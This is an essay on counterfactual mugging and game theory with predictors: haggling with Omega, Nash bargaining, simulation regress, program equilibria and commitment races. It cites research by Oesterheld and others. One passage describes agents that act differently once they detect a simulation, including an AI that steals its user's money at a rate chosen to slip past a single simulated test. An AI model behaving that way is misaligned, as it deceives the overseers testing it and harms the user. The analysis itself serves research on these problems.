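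Whether the plan is harmless depends on how Omega treats people who haggle. If it considers only what she would have paid in the end, she averages the same $4,950 as someone who paid at once. But it might reward only people who would pay when first asked. She would then still lose $100 on tails but get nothing on heads, so opening with a lower offer would cost her $5,000 on average. Let a be the probability that Omega would accept $50 and b the probability that it excludes hagglers. Trying for the discount changes her average payoff by 25a − 5,000b dollars, so it's worthwhile only if acceptance is more than 200 times as likely as exclusion. Opening with $1 would save her $49.50 on average if Omega accepted, which lowers the required ratio to about 101, but Omega is presumably less likely to accept $1.

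A commenter argues that with Omega, "a silent decision is as effective" as a conversation, because Omega already knows how she decides. On this view, announcing her decision helps only if it makes her more likely to keep to it. The same must be true of announcing her lowest price, her patience or her willingness to leave. She would still have to speak on tails to find out how much to pay, since she can't see Omega's rule, but she couldn't tell Omega anything it didn't already know.

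If she wants Omega to lower its price, she has to be someone who would really walk away. She then faces the risk in the table above again, losing the whole $4,950 if she is wrong about Omega. Her willingness to leave gives Omega a reason to accept $50 only if Omega prefers that deal to none, and Nesov's story gives no hint of whether it does.

### What Omega stands to gain

If both sides care only about their average winnings in money, they have nothing to bargain over. Whatever one gains in either branch, the other loses, so the game is zero-sum. At a price of $100, she gains $4,950 on average at Omega's expense, and each dollar off the price gains her another 50 cents on average. Omega breaks even only at a price of $10,000, where she gains nothing by agreeing, so an Omega that wanted money would not have started the game.

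One commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* asks what use an omnipotent being could have for $100. Another observes that Omega leaves millions of dollars in boxes, so it may not mind giving money away and might even want people to win. A third suggests thinking of Omega as a mindless robot that burns the $100 and then destroys itself, so that nobody can pay out of a sense of obligation to it. The reply is that burning the money changes the game, because it is no longer zero-sum. Making Omega a mindless robot also rules out negotiation. A lower price would hurt nobody if the money is going to burn, but the robot wants nothing and has no reason to agree to one, so the person asked to pay can only find out which payments it counts.

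Omega might care about what people do rather than how much it collects. *Cheating Omega* supposes that the predictor's goal in Newcomb's problem is to cause one-boxing, in which case it would also want to keep its predictions accurate so that people keep believing them. In the mugging, the corresponding goal would be to get people to pay. An Omega with this goal has no reason to offer a discount to someone who would pay $100 anyway. It might well offer one to someone who would refuse to pay $100 but would pay $60, and since it can predict who would do this, it can offer discounts only to them. So a person would pay less if she really were the kind who refuses to pay $100. But if Omega would rather lose a few payers than encourage people to be like this, she would get no discount. Whether she or Omega gives way depends on what each can commit to.

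The remaining possibility is that Omega does want her money, and wants it more on tails than on heads. Perhaps it has debts to pay on tails and plenty to spare on heads. The mugging then works like insurance, with Omega giving up money in the branch where it is rich to receive some in the branch where it is poor.

Suppose Omega values each dollar it receives on tails as much as 200 dollars on heads. If she pays x dollars for the $10,000 prize, Omega's average gain, measured in heads dollars, is

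½ × 200x − ½ × 10,000 = 100x − 5,000.

Omega's average gain is zero when x is $50, so $50 is its reservation price, the lowest price at which it doesn't lose on average. Her average gain is 5,000 − x/2, so her reservation price is $10,000. Under the prior, any price in between leaves both better off on average.

Her upper limit, or reservation price, is the prize multiplied by (1 − t)/t, where t is the probability of the branch in which Omega asks for money. A commenter tests this limit with a case in which Omega says a quirk in your neurology would have led you to bet $100 against $46.32, and now asks you to pay up. This bet loses $26.84 on average. Another commenter replies that the correct answer to the calculation matters, not what the quirk would have made you do. Someone else reverses Nesov's figures, so that Omega asks for $10,000 and would have given you $100 if the coin had landed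 the other way. With a fair coin, being someone who pays loses $4,950 on average. But another commenter would want to be someone who pays if there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that Omega would ask for the money. At those odds, her limit for a $100 prize is about $100 billion.

With a fair coin and Nesov's prize, the gap between $50 and $10,000 is wide, and economists have a standard proposal for choosing a price within it. John Nash argued in 1950 that two bargainers should choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point, which is what each gets if they make no deal. He derived this from four conditions. No other available agreement should be better for both. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. Changing the units of either party's utility shouldn't change the agreement, and neither should removing options they wouldn't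 have chosen anyway.

If no deal means that nobody pays anything, the product here is

(100x − 5,000) × (5,000 − x/2) = 50 × (x − 50) × (10,000 − x).

The Nash product is largest halfway between the two reservation prices, at x = (50 + 10,000)/2 = $5,025. At that price she gains $2,487.50 on average, about half of what she would gain by paying the $100 that Omega asked for. She should therefore be wary of a fair negotiation, because Omega's opening request was already far below the price that Nash's method recommends.

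This doesn't depend much on the figure of 200. If Omega values a tails dollar at k heads dollars, its reservation price is 10,000/k and the Nash price is 5,000 + 5,000/k. Omega gains from a price of $100 only if k is more than 100, so if Omega asks for $100 because it benefits, the Nash price must be between $5,000 and $5,050. The Nash price is below $100 only when the two reservation prices add up to less than $200. With a prize of $120 and k still at 200, Omega would accept anything above 60 cents, she would pay up to $120, and the Nash price is $60.30.

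These prices assume that the two sides start with no deal. If she can instead always go back to Omega's original terms, the disagreement point is the $100 deal, which gives her an average of $4,950 and gives Omega 5,000 heads dollars. A lower price would be worse for Omega and a higher one would be worse for her, so they would not both agree to a change. She would have to threaten to refuse to pay $100 to get a discount, and Omega would have to threaten to withdraw its offer to get a higher price.

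They could both still gain if they were also willing to change the prize. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, another LessWrong post, shows how much can depend on what the bargainers are allowed to exchange. Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens, each worth a cent to Alice and $10 million to Bob. If they can only divide the tokens, the Nash solution gives them 50 each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob $500 million. But if Bob can pay Alice, he should take all the tokens and give her half of the billion dollars they are worth to him. The post argues that it is a mistake to treat dividing the tokens as the only option, because people can usually find some way to compensate each other.

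Keeping the prize at $10,000 is a restriction of the same kind. If Omega values tails dollars so highly, she should give it more of them and ask for a much larger prize in return. Let y be the prize. Her average gain is (y − x)/2 and Omega's is (200x − y)/2 in heads dollars. Since they can transfer heads dollars one for one by changing y, the Nash solution gives them equal gains, which means that

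y = 100.5x.

At a price of $5,025, the prize should then be about $505,000, not $10,000. At a price of $100, it should be $10,050. Nesov's terms are within $50 of an even split for an Omega with these values, so $100 looks far too low if they bargain over the price but almost exactly right if they bargain over the prize. If she wants better terms from this Omega, she has a stronger case for asking for the extra $50 on heads than for a lower price on tails, because the extra $50 would give her no more than an equal share. But that request, too, can only help her if Omega's rule already allowed for it.

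A commenter on the side-payments post disputes that bargainers should split their gains equally, arguing that a purely rational Alice should expect no more than $1, the most she could get by taking every token herself. The reply is that Bob can't earn his billion without her agreement, so they are equally necessary and should gain equally. The same disagreement arises over Omega's price. An updateless agent who believed that Omega would never take less than $9,999 would still accept that price, because the deal would be worth 50 cents to her on average.

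## How a predictor can simulate an offer

To allow for offers below $100, Omega has to work out, when the coin lands heads, how a conversation would have gone if it had landed tails, including what Omega itself would have said. If Omega's replies depend on what it predicts, the prediction partly depends on itself, and there may be no correct prediction or several. Game theorists have studied similar problems with computer programs that predict one another. The worked examples about Omega below apply their methods to Nesov's numbers.

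### The agent as a function of the conversation

Let A be a function that takes everything the two parties have said so far and returns the agent's next message or act. For one haggler, it might look like this:

- Omega asks for $100: she offers $60.
- Omega asks for $100, she offers $60, Omega says yes: she pays $60.
- Omega asks for $100, she offers $60, Omega says no: she pays $100.

Omega's side of the conversation is a similar function, O. To find out how a conversation would end, Omega runs A and O in turn, adding each result to the transcript, until she pays or leaves. The original mugging needs one run of A, and a conversation with ten replies from Omega needs eleven. If Omega also wants to know how she would have responded to replies it wouldn't have given, and each of its replies is a yes or a no, it needs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 runs.

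The function A describes what she would say and do, but not why. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies how programs can cooperate, defends a similar restriction in *49* (Filan 2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP. He thinks most people would agree that a fair decision problem should depend on how someone behaves and not on which decision theory she follows. He points out that a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself won't cooperate with a copy that has one extra space in its code. An Omega that rewarded people for having the right code would be misled just as easily by trivial differences. Nobody has source code for a human being, so in Nesov's story we have to assume that Omega knows A.

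### Predictions that depend on themselves

If O is an ordinary function of the words so far, Omega only has to run the conversation. The trouble starts if Omega consults its own prediction before it replies. Suppose it accepts $60 if it predicts that she will end up paying $60, and refuses if it predicts that she will end up paying $100. On heads, it then has to reason as follows:

1. Omega needs P, the amount she would have ended up paying on tails.
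2. It runs A on its opening request, and A returns an offer of $60.
3. It needs its own reply to that offer, which depends on P.
4. To find P, it goes back to step 1.

This never ends, so Omega could instead guess P and check the guess. If it guesses $60, it says yes and the haggler pays $60. If it guesses $100, it says no and she pays $100. Both guesses are right, so her function doesn't determine P, and Omega could choose whichever price it likes.

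For some other agents, any guess Omega makes will be wrong. Suppose an agent asks Omega what it predicts she will do, and pays only if it predicts that she will refuse.

| What she does | If Omega says she will pay | If Omega says she will refuse | Accurate predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | Pays | Pays | She pays |
| Does whatever Omega predicts | Pays | Refuses | Both |
| Pays only if predicted to refuse | Refuses | Pays | None |

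An honest Omega can't give the third agent an accurate answer, so no predictor can be right about every agent and also tell all of them what it predicts. The original mugging avoids this problem because Omega doesn't announce a prediction on tails.

Omega could do better by giving a probability. Let F(r) be the chance that she pays after hearing that Omega puts the probability at r. Omega is right if F(r) = r. If F is continuous, at least one such r exists, because F(0) is at least 0 and F(1) is at most 1, so F(r) must equal r somewhere between them. For example, if she pays with probability 1 − r, Omega is right to say ½. But if she pays whenever r is below ½ and refuses otherwise, F is discontinuous, and again no answer Omega can give is accurate.

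### Stopping the regress

The simplest remedy is for Omega to fix its replies in advance, for instance by accepting any offer of $50 or more. Its reply then depends only on her words. Omega can also use a fixed rule that takes her later behaviour into account, such as "accept $60 only from someone who would leave if I said no". This sounds circular, but Omega can run A on a transcript that ends with "no" whether or not it will actually say no. The haggler would pay $100 after a refusal, so Omega refuses. Someone who would leave gets her discount. The contrarian gets no answer to her question, and Omega only has to predict what she does after hearing nothing. (If she decides what to say by simulating Omega, the circle opens again.)

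An Omega that insists on consulting its prediction could limit how many levels it simulates. At the bottom level, it gives a default reply. At each higher level, it predicts the conversation by assuming it will give the reply from the level below. This always finishes, but the default can determine the price. If the default is to refuse $60, the haggler pays $100, so Omega predicts $100 at the next level and refuses again, and she ends up paying $100 however many levels there are. If the default is to accept, she pays $60. With the contrarian, the prediction flips at every level, so the final prediction depends on whether the number of levels is odd or even, and it is wrong either way.

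In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes ending the simulation at random. His program plays the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. With some small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates the other player's program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two copies play each other, each simulates the other, which runs its own simulation, and so on until one of these programs reaches the ε case and cooperates. Each level above copies that move, so both players are certain to cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

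We can apply the same idea to a single offer of $60. With probability ε, Omega says yes without predicting anything. Otherwise, it simulates the conversation, with a copy of itself giving the replies, and says yes if the simulated agent ends up paying $60. If ε is 1%, Omega runs an average of 99 nested simulations before one of them stops. The innermost Omega says yes and its haggler pays $60, so the Omega one level up also says yes, and so on up to the real conversation, where the haggler is certain to pay $60. If Omega's default were no, she would be certain to pay $100. Stopping at random avoids having to pick an arbitrary depth, but Omega still has to choose a default, and that choice changes what this haggler pays by $40.

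It doesn't help with the contrarian either. If each Omega that stops predicts that she will refuse, the top-level Omega predicts refusal with probability 1/(2 − ε), which is 50.25% when ε is 1%. Whichever answer it gives, she does the opposite, so its prediction is always wrong.

Running time is a further problem. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a post that writes Oesterheld's program out as code, points out that the program may run for a long time. The problem gets much worse if Omega simulates two conversations before replying, one in which it says yes and one in which it says no, and a copy of Omega does the same inside each. The number of simulations then doubles at almost every level. The calculation finishes with probability ε/(1 − ε), or about 1% if ε is 1%, and is certain to finish only if ε is at least one half. If all the simulations at a given level share a single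 random draw, they stop together and the calculation always finishes, although it may be enormous by then. Without shared randomness, programs that simulate each other also can't achieve all the outcomes known to be possible for programs that read each other's code, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) prove in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

The resemblance to tit for tat goes further if both players watch the simulations. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), the players observe a simulation of their interaction before acting, and this simulation contains others. The paper proves that such a game is equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with later rounds counting for less. Nested simulations can therefore have the same effect as repeated rounds, even though Nesov's Omega meets the player only once.

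### When prediction costs money

Omega predicts everyone for free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which prediction is expensive and the predictor can choose to skip it. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage them. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has told the AI to defect, it takes everything, so Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Alice expects the AI to defect, so she declines to use it.

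Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code, so that for $7,000 Alice can have a programmer simulate the AI and learn what it will do. An outcome in which she always simulates and Bobble always cooperates would not be stable. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it without simulating, and Bobble would then defect.

In the equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, both sides therefore randomize. Let d be the probability that Bobble defects and s the probability that Alice simulates, with payoffs in thousands of dollars. Alice expects 25(1 − d) − 100d from blind trust and 25(1 − d) − 7 from simulating, since she walks away if she discovers a defector. These are equal when d = 7/100. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating, whether or not Alice checks, and expects 150(1 − s) from defecting. These are equal when s = 5/6. So Alice simulates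 five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly, and Bobble defects 7% of the time. Compared with walking away, Alice gains 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25, or $16,250, and Bobble gains $25,000. The bad equilibrium, in which Bobble probably defects and Alice walks away without checking, also remains.

For any simulation cost between zero and $20,000, Kovařík and colleagues find an equilibrium in which Alice simulates with probability 5/6. That probability makes Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so it stays the same when simulation gets cheaper. Bobble's rate of defection falls with the cost, since it is 1% for every $1,000 of the cost. Above $20,000, Alice always walks away.

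They prove that something similar holds in many other games. Suppose both players would be better off if the simulated player could commit to an act in advance. Then, if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, there is a new equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation. The proof excludes some games with ties in the payoffs. But in a zero-sum game, only the simulator can benefit, and in some games simulation hurts both players. In their example, two people are considering going into business together, and one would protect his share of the profits with a password. If his partner can easily simulate his choice of password, he will refuse to go into business with her.

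In most work on Newcomb's problem, the predictor follows a fixed rule and isn't a strategic player. This is true of Nesov's Omega, which could therefore avoid nearly all the work of predicting what people would do. Suppose that on heads it checks a fraction s of people and pays everyone else without checking. A policy of refusing on tails saves $50 on average and loses $5,000 × s, so paying is better if Omega checks more than 1% of people. Suppose Omega also takes whatever people give it on tails, but rewards those it checks only if they would pay the full $100. A policy of paying $60 saves $20 on average, so it is worse than paying in full if Omega checks more than 0.4% of people. But if Omega could change its mind, it would be in Alice's position. Once everyone paid, it would have no reason to check anyone, and people who expected this could stop paying.

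Alice also learns exactly what the AI will do, even if it chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, so she learns only the probabilities. In this version, a trustworthy robot earns her and Bob $20,000 each, and simulating it costs her $2,000. Instead of a robot that always cooperates, Bob could submit one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust it. By the same reasoning, he can lower the probability to just over 83%, where Alice barely breaks even on average by trusting the robot. She then can't recover the $2,000 cost of simulation, and the only equilibrium is for her to walk away.

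Bob's robot resembles the mugging player who uses a quantum device to pay with probability 51%, and the remedy is similar. Alice needs a partial-trust option, between full trust and none, that would earn each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and cost her only $25,000 if it defects. She prefers this option to full trust if the chance of cooperation falls below about 88%. Partial trust is worse for Bob, so he doesn't lower the chance below that point. Similarly, if Omega makes the chance of a prize equal to the chance of payment, the player loses something whenever she lowers her probability of paying.

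All of this fails if the simulated agent can tell that it is in a simulation, because it could then pay Omega in the simulation and refuse in reality, for an average of $5,000 instead of $4,950. Later papers treat an agent that can't tell as absent-minded, meaning that it may have faced the same choice before without remembering it. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives the example of an AI that can invest its user's money, which is worth 1 to it, or steal the money, which is worth 3. The user simulates the AI once and walks away if it steals in the simulation. An AI that steals with probability q gets (1 − q)(1 + 2q) on average. This is highest, at 9/8, when q = ¼, so one simulation doesn't make the AI honest. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) considers simulators that may test an agent several times in a row, so that the chance of a sometimes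 misbehaving agent escaping notice falls exponentially with the number of tests. In the mugging, one simulation is enough, because an agent that pays with probability q in both the simulation and reality gains $4,950 × q on average and so does best by always paying.

### The thought that you may be the simulation

If the simulated person can't tell that she is in a simulation, the real person can't tell that she isn't. Someone who has just heard that the coin landed tails might exist only in Omega's prediction, with the real coin showing heads. If so, paying costs the real person nothing and causes her to receive $10,000. Let p be the probability that she is the simulation. Paying is then worth

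p × $10,000 − (1 − p) × $100,

which is positive if p is above 100/10,100, or about 1%. Even a causal decision theorist can accept this calculation.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines this argument in detail and lists several earlier proponents, including Scott Aaronson, Radford Neal and Jessica Taylor. In Newcomb's problem, someone who thinks she is equally likely to be the real agent or the simulation expects to gain 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 by taking one box instead of two.

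The right value of p in the mugging depends on when Omega runs its simulation. If Omega runs it only when the coin lands heads, then one person in each branch is told that the coin landed tails, so p is ½ and paying is worth $4,950. An updateless agent gets the same figure by ignoring the result of the toss. If Omega always simulates her before the toss, two people in the tails branch are told that the coin landed tails, and one of them is a simulation whose answer Omega never uses. Philosophers disagree about how to divide one's credence in such cases, but she should pay on either view. "Thirders" count copies and give each of the three possibilities a third, so paying is worth ⅓ × $10,000 − ⅓ × $100 = $3,300. "Halfers" keep heads at one half and split the rest between the two people in the tails branch, so paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ¼ × $100 = $4,975.

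She may also doubt that Omega predicts by simulating people at all. Let s now be the probability that it does, and assume it runs the simulation only when the coin lands heads. The odds that she is the simulation are then s to 1, since a real person is told the coin landed tails whenever it does, but a simulated person is told this only if the coin lands heads and Omega uses simulations. Paying is worthwhile if s is above 1%.

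Cooper and colleagues prove that if the predictor's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's probability of choosing each action, beliefs about being a simulation can always make the policy that was best in advance acceptable to a causal decision theorist who is a thirder. A policy is acceptable if, when she expects to follow it, she has no reason to depart from it. Other policies may also be acceptable. In one of their examples, a variant of the prisoner's dilemma between twins, the best policy is to cooperate with probability about 0.88 and the worst is to cooperate with probability about 0.36, and both are acceptable.

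Simulations can also lead an agent to accept a losing version of the mugging. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails and offers only $100 on heads, so that paying loses 50 cents on average. On heads, Omega runs two simulations of the agent and gives the $100 only if both pay. When she is asked to pay, she has a ⅔ chance of being a simulation. If she expects the other simulation to pay, her own payment is worth ⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101 = $33, so she can conclude that she should pay, even though the policy loses money. If she expects the other simulation to refuse, she should refuse too.

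The general result also doesn't cover predictors whose behaviour changes abruptly with the agent's probability of paying. An Omega that rewards everyone who is more likely than not to pay is one, because it gives the prize only if that probability is above one half. Cooper and colleagues show that for some of these predictors, no reasonable way of assigning credence to being a copy supports the best policy.

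Besides these technical limits, the argument depends on two assumptions that people may reject. One is that the simulated person cares about the real person's money. She will presumably stop existing when Omega has its answer, so if she cares only about what happens to her, she has no reason to pay. One can reply that she has all the real person's memories and aims, and that by any test she could apply, they were the same person until a few seconds ago. Someone who thinks that survival requires a continuous body won't find this convincing. But she doesn't have to care very much. If p is ½, she only needs to value a dollar for the real person at more than one cent.

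The other assumption is that Omega predicts her by creating someone who is conscious. A good judge of character can often predict people without doing this. A predictor might also look for a proof of what she will do, which is how some of the programs in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) decide whether to cooperate. Proofs may be impractical when the other program is something like a large neural network, according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, but Omega has no such limits. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is sure to act exactly as she does, even if it isn't a simulation of her. This makes the argument more general but much stranger, because while an agent can easily wonder whether she is in a simulation, it is hard to see what it would mean for her to wonder whether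 she is a line in a proof.

Because of this assumption, her answer can depend on how Omega makes its predictions. If two Omegas offered the same terms and were equally accurate, she would still pay the one that simulates people and refuse the one that reads their characters. A causal decision theorist can defend this, since paying causes the prize only when Omega simulates her. An updateless agent pays both. Simulation also raises a problem about Omega's honesty. If the person hearing about tails is a simulation and the coin really landed heads, Omega has told her something false. Nesov stipulates that Omega is trustworthy, so she could conclude that she is real. The argument then works only if the simulated Omega was talking about a simulated coin, or if honesty covers only what Omega tells real people.

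Someone who pays for this reason should also be more willing to haggle than an updateless agent, unless p is at least ½. Suppose again that she offers $60 and that a refusal is final. If Omega counts the offer with probability q, the offer is worth q × (10,000p − 60(1 − p)) dollars to her, which she should compare with the value of paying in full.

| Probability that she is the simulation | Value of paying $100 | Chance of success needed to offer $60 |
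|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4,950 | 99.6% |
| 10% | $910 | 96.2% |
| 2% | $102 | 72.2% |
| 1% | $1 | 2.5% |

If the person asked to pay thinks there is only a 1% chance that she is the simulation, paying $100 is barely worth it to her, so she risks almost nothing by offering $60 instead. But her simulated self would reason the same way and also offer $60, and if Omega insists on $100, the real person gets nothing when the coin lands heads.

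## Which deal results when both sides can commit

So far, Omega's rule has been fixed and the person asked for money has had to guess it. But an Omega that wants her money could choose its rule as carefully as she chooses her policy. Suppose again that Omega values a dollar on tails as much as 200 dollars on heads. With a prize of $10,000, its reservation price is then $50 and hers is $10,000. If both can commit, which price in this range will they agree on?

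### A game with thousands of equilibria

Suppose each side fixes one number before the toss without seeing the other's. She fixes x, the amount she will offer on tails, and Omega fixes m, the lowest offer it will accept. If x is at least m, she pays x on tails and gets the $10,000 on heads. Otherwise, neither side pays anything. Economists call this a demand game.

If both numbers equal p, where p is anything from $50 to $10,000, neither side can gain by changing only its own number. If she offered more than p, she would pay more for the same prize, and if she offered less, she would lose a deal that, on average, usually gains her money and at worst breaks even. If Omega raised its minimum, it would lose the deal too, and if it lowered its minimum, she would still pay p. Every such p is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which gives 9,951 of these equilibria in whole dollars.

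There are also equilibria with no deal. Suppose she offers $20 and Omega's minimum is $12,000. She could get a deal only by offering more than the prize is worth to her, and Omega could get one only by accepting less than its reservation price. So neither has a reason to change position, although both would gain from any price between $50 and $10,000.

| Equilibrium | Her average gain | Omega's average gain (heads dollars) |
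|---|---|---|
| Both choose $50 | $4,975 | 0 |
| Both choose $100 | $4,950 | 5,000 |
| Both choose $5,025 | $2,487.50 | 497,500 |
| Both choose $10,000 | $0 | 995,000 |
| No deal | $0 | 0 |

The $100 in Nesov's story is one equilibrium among many. If the player expects Omega to require at least $100, she should offer $100, and if Omega expects her to offer exactly $100, it can't do better than accept it. The same is true of $9,999 and of $5,025. The latter is the Nash bargaining solution, though the demand game gives no reason to prefer it.

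One can shorten the list by assuming that she pays her full offer whenever it meets Omega's minimum, and that her offer doesn't depend on that minimum. A higher minimum then never earns Omega more. If she offers $300, Omega collects $300 with a minimum of $50 or of $300, and gets nothing with a minimum of $301. A careful Omega would therefore choose $50, and she would offer $50. If the rules instead set the price halfway between her offer and Omega's minimum, a higher minimum would sometimes earn Omega more, and every matching price would still be an equilibrium. The argument also fails if she can find out what the minimum is, because her offer could then depend on it.

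### Who leads when one side predicts the other

The leader is the party that fixes its policy first, and the follower is the party that responds. If she leads, she offers $50, or a cent more if Omega must gain something to agree, and Omega's best response is to count the offer as payment. If Omega leads, it sets its minimum at $10,000, or at $9,999 to leave her an expected gain of 50 cents.

When Omega is a predictor, a side leads if the other side's policy depends on its own. Timing doesn't settle who leads, because Omega predicts before the agent acts but does so by looking at her policy. Suppose Omega predicts the most she would offer and then chooses the minimum that suits it best. If she would pay at most $50, Omega foresees this and settles for $50, so she leads. But suppose Omega's minimum is $10,000 whatever it predicts, and it uses the prediction only to decide who gets the prize.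 Then she has to take its rule as given, and Omega leads even though it can predict her perfectly.

In Nesov's version, Omega leads by committing to a price of $100. This leaves the agent with an expected $4,950, only $25 less than the $4,975 she could have had by leading herself.

Kovařík and colleagues find that a player who is certain to simulate the other becomes the follower. This happens in their model when someone subsidises simulation, so that the simulator always uses it. In one of their examples, the simulator would rather not have the ability at all. The simulator chooses the row, the simulated player chooses the column, and the simulator's payoff comes first:

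| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses Left, which is better for him whatever the row player does. She answers with Down and gets 2. If she is going to simulate him, he knows she will answer Left with Down, which gives him 1, and Right with Up, which gives him 2. He therefore chooses Right, and she gets only 1. The model assumes that the simulator always makes the best response to what she learns. An Omega that kept its minimum at $10,000 whatever it learned would violate this assumption and would keep the lead.

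Soares and Fallenstein discuss a similar game, due to Vladimir Slepnev, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A human and an updateless agent that can simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The human knows little about her opponent except that it is a superb predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, it will foresee this and write 1, so she writes 9, and it writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better predictions leave an agent worse off.

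A LessWrong discussion of this game, *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, helps explain the result. One commenter notes that the same thing would happen if the human showed her number and left the room before the other player chose. Another compares the game to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. An omniscient driver would lose to a determined one, because he would foresee that the other wasn't going to swerve and would have to swerve himself. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. In a smaller version of the game, where the numbers may add up to at most 3, writing 1 earns the human a certain $1, while writing 2 earns her $2 if the predictor foresees it and nothing if it doesn't. Writing 2 therefore earns more on average whenever the predictor is right more than half the time.

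Someone in the discussion asks why the predictor doesn't modify itself to write 9 every time. That would work against a human who knew about the modification, since she would then write 1. But if she still believed that the predictor would adapt to her, both would write 9 and get nothing. A fixed demand helps only if the other side takes it into account. The same is true for Omega in the demand game, where a minimum of $10,000 earns it nothing from someone who assumes that predictors always give way.

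### When the agent can predict Omega

The person asked for money might also be able to predict what Omega will do, and this can hurt her too. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses "agent simulates predictor", a puzzle it credits to Gary Drescher, with a formal model by Slepnev. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate her, so it relies on general reasoning about how she thinks. She can simulate the predictor, so she finds out whether it put the million in the box. She then treats the contents as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without simulating her, so it leaves the box empty. She gets $1,000, while an agent with less computing power might have got the million.

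The post describes two cases in which the agent and Omega both search for mathematical proofs about each other. One side uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and can search proofs of any length. The other side uses ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, but can only search proofs up to a certain length. ZFC is the stronger system and can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound.

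If Omega uses Peano arithmetic and the agent uses ZFC, she can prove that Omega will predict one-boxing exactly when she one-boxes, so she takes one box and gets the million. If they swap systems, she can trace Omega's search to its result, but she can't prove that Omega's axioms are sound. She therefore doesn't see the prediction as depending on her choice. She takes both boxes and finds the large one empty. The outcome depends on whether she can prove that the prediction will match her choice, which extra computing power doesn't guarantee. According to a comment under the post, two-boxing might be right for an agent who can't tell whether the predictor's reasoning is consistent.

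Something similar can happen with prices. If she works out that Omega's minimum is $9,999 and best-responds by offering $9,999, an Omega that expects this has a good reason to set its minimum there. If she couldn't see the minimum, or would offer $50 whatever it was, an Omega that responds to her policy would gain nothing from setting a high one. This gives her a reason to refuse to look at Omega's minimum, but Omega could refuse to look at her policy for the same reason. If both refuse, they might easily choose incompatible numbers.

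### Programs that read each other

Perhaps the two sides could avoid this if each could see the other's policy completely. Game theorists study this possibility with program games, in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an act. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives the example of two "CliqueBots", which cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma only with exact copies of themselves and defect against any other program.

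Moshe Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem" for program equilibrium in 2004. Roughly, programs can sustain any possible outcome in which each player gets at least as much as they could guarantee for themselves. The method is much like the CliqueBot's. In the demand game, both sides could submit the following text:

- If the other program is identical to this one, the agent offers $100 and Omega counts it.
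- Otherwise, the agent offers nothing and Omega counts nothing below $10,000.

Neither side gains by submitting something else, because there would then be no deal worth having. The same is true if the price is $5,025 or $9,999 instead of $100. In the prisoner's dilemma, transparency is useful because it adds a cooperative equilibrium to a game that had none. The demand game already had an equilibrium at every acceptable price, and transparency removes none of them. Programs that compare texts can even make agreement harder. If her program is written for $101 and Omega's for $100, they get no deal, although in the original game she would have paid $101 and Omega would have gladly accepted.

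*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes this as a general limitation of folk theorems. Players who can commit jointly could adopt any of these outcomes, but to agree that a particular one is an improvement, they may first have to agree on what would happen without it. If she expects a price of $50 and Omega expects $10,000, neither will think $5,025 is an improvement.

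In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) show how such expectations can lead to disaster even when both programs are fully visible. Two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting for them. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both people get nothing. Each person thinks the other has probably submitted a program that chooses its owner's favourite slot unless it faces a program that will never give way. If so, the best reply is a program that never gives way. Although they could have submitted programs that respond to each other's code, both people submit one that never gives way, and they don't meet.

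### Commitment races

Each side wants the other to adapt, so each has a reason to commit early. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) named this danger in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they make threats they expect to work, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. When two of them divide something, the one who commits first can take nearly everything.

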